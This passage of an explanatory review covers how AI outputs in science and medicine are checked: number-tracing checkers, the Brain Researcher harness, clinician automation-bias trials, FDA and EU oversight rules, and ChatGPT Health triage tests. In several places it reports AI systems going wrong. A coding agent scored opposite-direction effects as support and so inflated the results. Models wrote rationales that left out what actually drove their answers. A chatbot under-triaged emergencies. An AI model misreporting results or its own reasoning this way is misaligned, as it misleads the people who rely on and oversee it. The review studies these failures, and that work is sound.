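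A program that only looks for a number somewhere in the files will miss most of these errors. On this material it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the number belongs to the quantity that the paper describes. It works in three steps:

1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
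2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to each matching value, and keeps the best score.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers. The real number has to score higher than all of them, which guards against coincidental matches.

The score is

score = shared words ÷ (√words in either text × √words in the paper's text)

and has to reach at least 0.12. Suppose the antibiotic study reports a cure rate of 81.3% for women on the half dose, in a sentence with ten meaningful words. If the matching value has the label "cure rate women half dose", all five words appear in the sentence, so the score is 5 ÷ (√10 × √10), or 0.50. If the only match is a line recording 81.3 seconds of computing time, with no words in common, the score is 0 and the checker withholds its approval.

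The checker approved 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those approvals were correct according to the human labels, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On papers the researchers had set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 approvals were correct. But when the researchers adjusted for how they chose the sample, the checker's approval rate was only 23% of all results. Most of the results it didn't approve were traceable too, so a missing approval is a reason to look further and not a sign of misconduct.

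The checker can also approve a claim that assigns a number to the wrong patient group. In the invented study, suppose 81.3% was really the cure rate for men. The label "cure rate men half dose" shares four words with the sentence about women, so it scores 0.38, well above the threshold. If none of the slightly different numbers appears in the files, the checker will approve the false claim. Confusing similar patient groups is an obvious danger in medical research, so a hospital would need to test for this error before relying on the 92% figure.

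A language model given the same evidence approved more of the correct results than the checker did, but it also approved 19 of the 53 false ones, compared with the checker's 7. Among results the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both the model and the checker approved were traceable.

### Brain Researcher and the evidence from the run

A correctly copied number can still come from a poor analysis. This risk is especially high in brain imaging, because researchers make many defensible choices in getting from a scan to a result. When 70 teams analysed the same set of brain scans, no two followed the same procedure, and their conclusions differed substantially.

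Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, cite that experiment as a reason for building Brain Researcher, a harness for agents that analyse brain scans. Before an analysis, it can record the question, permitted methods and success criteria in a sealed plan, so that later changes are detectable. Afterwards, a verification layer examines the plan, executed steps, logs, output files and quality checks instead of relying on the agent's account alone, so a fluent explanation can't substitute for a missing result.

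The checks cover five kinds of validity:

| Validity | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Statistical | Does the model fit the study design, with a correction for running many tests? |
| Measurement | Did head movement or poor image quality distort the data? |
| Construct | Does the task measure the mental process that the claim names? |
| Generalisation | Did the analyst keep the test data separate from the training data? |
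| Claim | Does the wording imply a cause or a clinical use that the evidence doesn't support? |

Serious faults block a claim until someone fixes them. One such fault is rescaling the data before splitting it into training and test groups, which leaks information about the test group into training. Lesser faults, such as a missing random seed, produce a warning. The harness enforces only the rules that its developers have implemented as fixed programs. Many of the other rules are guidance for human reviewers.

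Each claim in the published case studies ends in one of six states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | It holds in most of the permitted analyses, no single defensible choice reverses it, and it passes the checks its wording requires |
| Qualified | It holds only under stated conditions |
| Revised | It failed a check, and a redesigned version passed |
| Blocked | A problem with the design, resources, sample size or validity keeps it exploratory |
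| Rejected | It fails the relevant statistical, replication or support test |
| Deferred | It passed the internal checks but awaits a further test, such as outside replication |

One case study used scans of 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 without. The researchers had predicted that the two groups would differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. Brain Researcher ran many versions of the analysis, including 24 distinct combinations of methods that tested this prediction. Half of them supported it. Every combination that used either of two standard correlation measures did, and none that used either of two other measures did. The claim was labelled "qualified" because its support depended on the choice of measure. A scientist who had run only one version would not have seen this dependence.

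The same case exposed an error in the automated review. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the scoring. It counted every statistically significant difference as support, even those in the opposite direction from the prediction, so support looked almost universal. The verification layer didn't flag the error, but a human reviewer found it by inspecting the code and results. The team then added a check on the direction of effects and a warning when a general-purpose agent takes over.

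In the other two case studies run with collaborating scientists, the system withheld weak claims. It rejected five predicted links between brain connectivity and behaviour in people with cocaine addiction. It also blocked a comparison of cultures because each subgroup had six to eight entries, fewer than the recommended minimum of 17.

Zijiao Chen and colleagues also tested the verification layer on 60 prepared cases. It accepted none of the 16 invalid cases and blocked none of the five valid ones. With so few invalid cases, the true rate of accepting flawed claims could still be as high as 19%. The researchers assembled the cases after adding the check on direction, so the test couldn't measure how the system handles unforeseen errors. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show how often flawed claims would go undetected in real research.

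Two further tests measured the harness as a whole. On 60 requests, seven models' first choice of tool was acceptable 93.6% of the time with the harness, up from 23.3% without it. On 50 questions, the harness raised the share of claims with verifiable supporting evidence from 4.6% to 22.0%. Among the claims that still lacked such evidence with Brain Researcher, 65% cited a real but off-topic source, and none was clearly fabricated. As with the misattributed numbers, checking that a source exists would not have caught the main problem.

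### Trying to prove a claim wrong

An agent can run hundreds of tests in a day, so some will look significant by chance. If it runs up to five independent tests of a false claim and stops as soon as one has a p-value below 0.05, it has a 23% chance of finding apparent support (1 − 0.95⁵).

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, a system designed to control this risk. One agent works out something that should be true if the main hypothesis is true and designs a test of it. Another runs the test and obtains a p-value. POPPER then combines the results by means of e-values, which measure evidence against chance. If there is no real effect, an e-value averages at most 1. One standard way to convert a p-value is

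e = 0.5 ÷ √p

Suppose three successive tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. The e-values are 5, 2.5 and 1.67, which multiply to 20.8. If there is no real effect, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many tests the agent runs and whenever it stops. A test that finds little evidence of an effect lowers the product. For example, a fourth p-value of 0.64 would give an e-value of 0.625 and reduce the product to 13.

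This guarantee holds only if each p-value is valid given the tests before it. An agent that ignores the direction of an effect, as the one in the schizophrenia study did, can produce a small p-value for a prediction that failed. The tests also have to be relevant. If an agent tests something that would be true even if the hypothesis were false, a small p-value is no evidence for the hypothesis.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who were not among Kosmos's developers, re-tested hypotheses from Kosmos about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. For each hypothesis, they asked how often randomly chosen genes would do as well as the ones Kosmos had named.

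| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict how strongly cells activate p53, a protective protein | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not significant |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
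| Twelve genes predict relapse after prostate radiotherapy | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% | Uncertain |

Concordance is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher risk score relapses first, so a concordance of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 12 genes beat most random sets on this measure, but 37% of random sets did as well as they did on another measure, the size of the difference in risk. Many sets of genes predict how a cancer will progress because they reflect how fast its cells divide, so Kosmos may have rediscovered this known signal.

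The verdicts at both extremes are too firm. With only four cell lines, 2 of the 24 possible orderings give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so chance alone would produce one 8% of the time. The data could hardly have confirmed the first claim even if it were true, so "unsupported" describes the result better than "false".

The support for CDO1 has the opposite weakness. Nusrat and Nusrat compared it with 10,000 random genes, and 39 of them (0.39%) did at least as well. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the same data for strong correlations, it was likely to find some gene this extreme whether or not that gene matters. The test shows that CDO1 is unusual in this dataset, but finding out whether it predicts anything requires new cell lines. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and that new data would be better.

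### New data and laboratory tests

Mitchener and colleagues report seven discoveries by Kosmos, each checked by experts, but the checks differ in strength. Three reproduce findings that other scientists had already made and that Kosmos did not access during its run. In one, Kosmos analysed the same measurements of cooled mouse brains as the original team and obtained almost identical sizes of change for the 15 leading molecules. This agreement is good evidence that its calculations were right, but it can't show whether another group of mice would respond in the same way.

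The developers asked their own data-analysis agent to test one claim about proteins in Alzheimer's disease five times on the original dataset, and all five runs supported it. As with the repeated audits of patient records, the runs can agree because the agent makes the same mistake every time. The developers also looked for the pattern in a public dataset from other Alzheimer's patients, which is a more demanding check.

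The best-tested example concerns neurons that are vulnerable in ageing. Kosmos found that, in older mice, these neurons had lower activity in the genes for flippases, enzymes that help keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. It proposed that these fats then become exposed and mark the neurons for removal by the brain's immune cells. The developers found a smaller decline in mouse data from another research group, and a comparable trend in tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease. The decline is therefore unlikely to be the result of a mistake in the first dataset. The proposed mechanism is less certain, because all three datasets measure only gene activity. To test it, a laboratory would have to block the flippases and see whether immune cells remove more neurons.

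Some agents' proposals have reached the laboratory. Mitchener and colleagues cite the Virtual Lab, which designed small antibodies that neutralise the COVID-19 virus. Among agents whose candidates face laboratory tests, Ding and colleagues include CRISPR-GPT, which helps design gene-editing experiments, and Robin, an earlier system from some of Kosmos's developers.

Even when an agent runs physical experiments, its claims depend on a correct reading of the measurements. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory that reported making dozens of new compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified them. A second team that repeats an agent's experiment therefore needs to analyse its own samples independently, because reusing the agent's analysis code could reproduce any mistakes in it.

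## Trials of clinicians who review AI reasoning

Researchers can wait for a second laboratory to test a claim, but a doctor with a patient usually has only the agent's answer, its rationale and a few minutes. The hospital still relies on the doctor to catch any errors. To test whether doctors do this, researchers can give them advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow the wrong advice.

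### Radiologists and three formats of advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether it helps to see the reasoning. In late 2025 they recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz, working from a few lines of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

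- 24 worked without a model.
- 24 saw one diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification.
- 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes. The table gives ranges because the results varied with whether the explanation accompanying a diagnosis was right or wrong.

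| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no model (95% confidence interval) | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

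Only the step-by-step format clearly improved accuracy. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with it than with the single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors.

Seeing the reasoning may have helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses in comparison with the list, but not in comparison with the bare diagnosis. The published percentages imply that radiologists followed 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses (30%) when they saw the reasoning and 34 of 120 (28%) when they saw only the diagnosis. The step-by-step format's whole advantage over the bare one, 7.2 points, came from the cases that GPT-4 got right. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 patients correctly in the step-by-step format and 15 in the bare one, and radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses slightly more often when they saw the reasoning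 (92% against 89%). Accepted correct diagnoses therefore made up 73.9% of all assessments with the reasoning and 66.7% without it.

The written reasoning made radiologists more willing to take good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. The evidence on bad advice is limited, because GPT-4 was wrong about only four patients in the step-by-step format. Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis also didn't necessarily find the right one. Spitzer and colleagues also compared only the cases on which all three formats were equally correct. The radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect.

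The result for the list is worrying because medical schools teach doctors to list alternatives to guard against premature closure. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. That can't be the full explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list.

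Radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital couldn't choose among them by asking its doctors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups.

### Trials with planted errors

Other researchers have put errors into the AI's output themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

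Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

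Those averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors did harm only in the other three cases, the loss on those was about 28 points.

Automation bias doesn't explain all of that loss. A physician who spotted an error and ignored the advice would have been working alone, and would probably have scored lower than one given correct advice. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of useful help. It does show that physicians with 20 hours of training still scored lower when the advice was wrong.

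Experience seems to help more, though not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82.3% and 45.5%. These suggestions gave only a category, but a study by Xu and colleagues included written explanations. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), laypeople who saw explanations of skin diagnoses showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

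These experiments contain far more errors than a good product should, so they measure how doctors respond to an error, not how often an error reaches a patient. In a randomised trial of a model that reads images of lung tissue, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. But doctors may check less carefully when errors are rare. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice on specialist consultations, warns that a model's high accuracy can make people more likely to accept its mistakes.

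In a trial of AMIE, the Google system Zohny discussed, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists usually identified these errors, and that cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists overlooked, so the true rate may be higher. Many of the reported hallucinations were easy to check against the record, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report didn't mention.

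### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors use citations, which give them something to check besides the model's own words. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to its sources. For each of 16 questions, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries first gave their own answer. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own.

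Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on what they thought of its sources:

| Situation | Good outcome | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
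| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was useful on average, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. But physicians who had the right answer gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases in which they believed that a source supported a wrong one.

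Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so the table doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. A physician who already believed CORA's answer might read an ambiguous source as supportive. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer. The groups with wrong advice are also small. Even so, the result shows that checking grounding has limits, because a real passage can appear to support an answer that is wrong for the patient. A doctor who has checked the passage may become more confident in that wrong answer.

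### Remedies and the time they take

Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's is an easy remedy to try. All of CORA's users committed first, and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. There was no comparison group that saw CORA's diagnosis first, so it is unknown whether committing first reduced that number.

A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared two orders, with the model giving either the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians did better in both cases than with conventional resources. This result concerns average accuracy and doesn't show which order makes doctors better at rejecting errors. Doctors who commit to an opinion first may also benefit less from suggestions. Spitzer and colleagues cite an experiment with family doctors in which suggestions helped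 if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards.

Highlighting the evidence has had mixed results. *AI Consilium* also describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

The best evidence for any remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two warnings. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The other showed a number and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families.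 Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two warnings together, so either may account for most of the effect. The overall score also combines doctors' resistance to bad advice with their acceptance of good advice. The traffic light is based on the output of other models. These can probably recognise a significant error that a researcher has planted in one model's advice, but if all the models share a mistake, the light turns green and the doctor has another reason to trust the wrong advice. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical rationales, reports that agreement between answers can hide reasoning that differs or that a model made up after answering.

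Checking also takes time. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians that found no significant benefit from GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the median time per case was 519 seconds with it and 565 without. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher in a later trial on managing patients but took longer.

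Both trials timed the whole case, so neither shows how long it takes to verify an agent's trace. A rough calculation suggests that few doctors would have time to read one in full. An average PhysicianBench task involves 27 tool calls, and reviewing them at 20 seconds each would take nine minutes, about as long as the physicians in Goh and colleagues' study spent on an entire case.

### How the FDA reads the right to review

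American law depends on a professional's ability to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) sets out the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
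2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It is intended to let her "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

GPT-4 would fail the first criterion as Spitzer and colleagues used it, because it analysed scans. The dosing agent has a better chance. Software that gives one specific instruction normally fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

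The FDA revised its reading of the criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance with a minor correction on 29 January. The full text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is not legally binding. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers give the professional:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the information it needs as input, and how good that information has to be;
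- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- the relevant facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA's example is an alarm for stroke or sepsis. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may qualify, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

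The FDA also considers how automated the software is, but sets no scale for measuring it. An agent that places an order by itself presumably leaves less room for review than one that only suggests the order. The FDA considers both urgency and automation because of automation bias, which, according to its guidance, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no alert prompted them.

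### The European oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. In the United States, by contrast, a professional's ability to review software's advice can exempt the software from device regulation. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Following an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

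In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had trained in evaluating a model's output critically. This suggests that awareness is not enough to protect them. The Act requires more than awareness, but the trial gives little reason to trust the protection if a developer supplies only a warning and an override button.

### What a reviewer would need to see

The same trial weakens the FDA's reasoning about time, because its physicians over-relied on advice even without an emergency. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, could consult other sources and didn't have to use ChatGPT. How hard advice is to check may matter as much as urgency. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

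The legal requirement also concerns what the software is intended to enable, and a developer can formally meet it by supplying the right information. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can work with that information, but it doesn't require a trial of whether users catch errors.

The "basis" for a recommendation is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the evidence that justifies the recommendation or whatever led the software to make it. The FDA's examples use both meanings. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure qualifies if, among other things, it shows how the patient's details match the guideline, which a doctor can check without knowing how the software works. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram doesn't qualify, partly because it doesn't tell the professional which key variables influenced its recommendation. A rationale can identify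 those variables only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what caused the recommendation.

A language model will readily write a paragraph about its key variables, but it may leave out the one that mattered, as two of Afolabi and colleagues' three models did with the planted hints. For the antibiotic dose, the rationale can supply only part of what a doctor needs:

| What the doctor needs to know | Does the rationale tell her? | More reliable source |
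|---|---|---|
| Which creatinine result the agent used, and its date | Yes, but she has to confirm it | The harness's log, linked to the laboratory result |
| Whether the agent opened the medicine list | It may claim so wrongly or leave it out | The log, compared with a list of required checks |
| Whether the calculation is right | Yes, if it shows the working | A conventional calculator program |
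| Whether an old discharge letter determined the dose | Only if the rationale is faithful | Perturbation tests, carried out before the hospital uses the agent |

The first three rows cover most of the risk for this dose, and a doctor could review them in a minute or two if the software put them on one screen. The fourth row matters more for a disputed diagnosis, where she has no formula to use. She can't run perturbation tests during a consultation, but the developer can. The FDA already recommends that developers describe their validation studies to users. Developers could include how often a misleading note in the chart changed the agent's answer, and how often the agent reported this influence in its rationale. Another trial could test whether doctors who see those figures catch more errors.

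## Tests and monitoring of systems in use

The doctors in those trials could overrule the model, but people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms usually have nobody who can do so. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used one for health information in the past year. Among people who use AI this way, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

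OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to a company count reported by Digital Health Insights. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it between 9 and 11 January, when it ran on GPT-5 mini, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

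### The ChatGPT Health test

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which covered every combination of four factors: whether the patient was white or Black, was a man or a woman, faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms. This produced 960 responses.

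ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had independently set the right level, with a kappa of 0.90. Half the vignettes had a single right level, and the results for those were:

| Right level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
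| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, choosing level C each time. It also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 52% under-triage rate is based on only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including these responses would cut the rate to 17% (33 of 192), so the figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers include. ChatGPT Health told patients with ketoacidosis to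 go to hospital in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it didn't.

### Explanations that name the danger

Each response included an explanation, and some explanations mentioned a danger that the recommendation did not reflect. In the asthma scenario, a 36-year-old man had used his inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health described his raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but played this down because he was "still speaking in full sentences" and the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. It recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of the 16 responses that included test results.

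The ketoacidosis errors were similar. The explanations named the condition, called it early or mild, and advised care outside hospital, although Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese vignettes, also found that a model repeatedly failed to give urgent advice in response to warning signs. It cautions that evaluators could easily miss this failure if they judged only how plausible the answers sounded.

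A grounding check would pass the statement about carbon dioxide because it is true. A simple program could catch the ketoacidosis errors by flagging any response that names the condition but doesn't recommend emergency care. The asthma errors are harder to catch automatically because the program would need a rule for how much a slightly raised value matters.

The explanations show that the model had the relevant facts and described them correctly. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that the explanations also revealed the mechanism of the failure, but the researchers didn't test whether the stated reasoning led to the recommendation.

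### A friend's opinion and a normal blood test

The 16 conditions also work as a perturbation test. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, someone else's opinion raised the share of responses with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

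According to the paper's abstract, the shift came from friends or relatives who minimised the symptoms. But according to the methods section, the added opinion could be false reassurance or a false alarm, which may be why only 21 of the 40 shifts overall were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. The opinions had no significant effect in cases where only one level of urgency was right. So ChatGPT Health did respond to irrelevant remarks, but mostly where either answer was defensible. The researchers measured changes in the recommendation, but not whether ChatGPT Health acknowledged the opinion's influence in its explanations.

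More troubling, ChatGPT Health did not reliably display its banner with the number of a suicide and crisis line. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. It appeared less reliably for patients who had identified a method than for one who had not. The banner is part of the platform around the model, so a test of GPT-5 mini alone would not have found this fault.

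### OpenAI's reply and a re-test in four formats

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresents its performance in real use. According to Digital Health Insights, the company also argued that it designed the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT is a work in progress and safety improvements are still coming.

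The test did forbid follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that they gave the chatbot clean clinical information, whereas real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Both points are reasonable, but neither side has settled the matter with data from real conversations.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how the format affects results. They ran one version of each of the 60 vignettes through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using three formats. The first used the original prompt. The second presented the case in a patient's words and let the model answer freely, and two judge models then converted the answer to a triage level. The third used the same rewritten case but required a single-letter answer. The table shows how often each system under-triaged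 the four emergency vignettes. The free-text column gives a range where the two judges differed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
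| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

In the fourth format, the researchers kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer. The under-triage rate was then 35%.

On the single version of each vignette that both groups ran, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies. It got 80.0% of all 60 vignettes right, compared with 81.8% for the newer models. The fall from 52% to 17% under the original prompt therefore doesn't show that the newer models are three times as safe. They did improve on the asthma patient with test results, whom all six sent to the emergency department every time.

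The 50% figure for free answers depends on how one scores advice that fits no level on the scale. The models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges scored this as level C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered level C appropriate and the advice safe. This reviewer also disagreed with the original physicians about the asthma patient, for whom emergency care may not be the only defensible answer.

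Of all the free-text answers, 60% made the decision to seek emergency care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. So the format matters, as OpenAI claimed, but these results don't vindicate the product. A conditional plan works only if the patient follows it, and this experiment had nobody to check the glucose. The researchers also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region.

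The answer format can raise or lower a model's score. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three of five models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100% when they could write freely. They concluded that natural wording corrects triage failures, but withdrew that general claim after the larger re-test. The asthma result still shows that a model's recommendation in prose can differ from its choice from a menu when the facts are identical, so a hospital should test whichever one its software will act on.

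More recent models still miss emergencies in free-text tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing problems. Its scale had a separate level for same-day care, which avoids the scoring problem above. On the 50 questions needing immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. This test also used single questions, and *CARE-Bench* notes that a single snapshot can't show whether a system changes its advice when the patient reveals more.

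### AMIE with a physician watching

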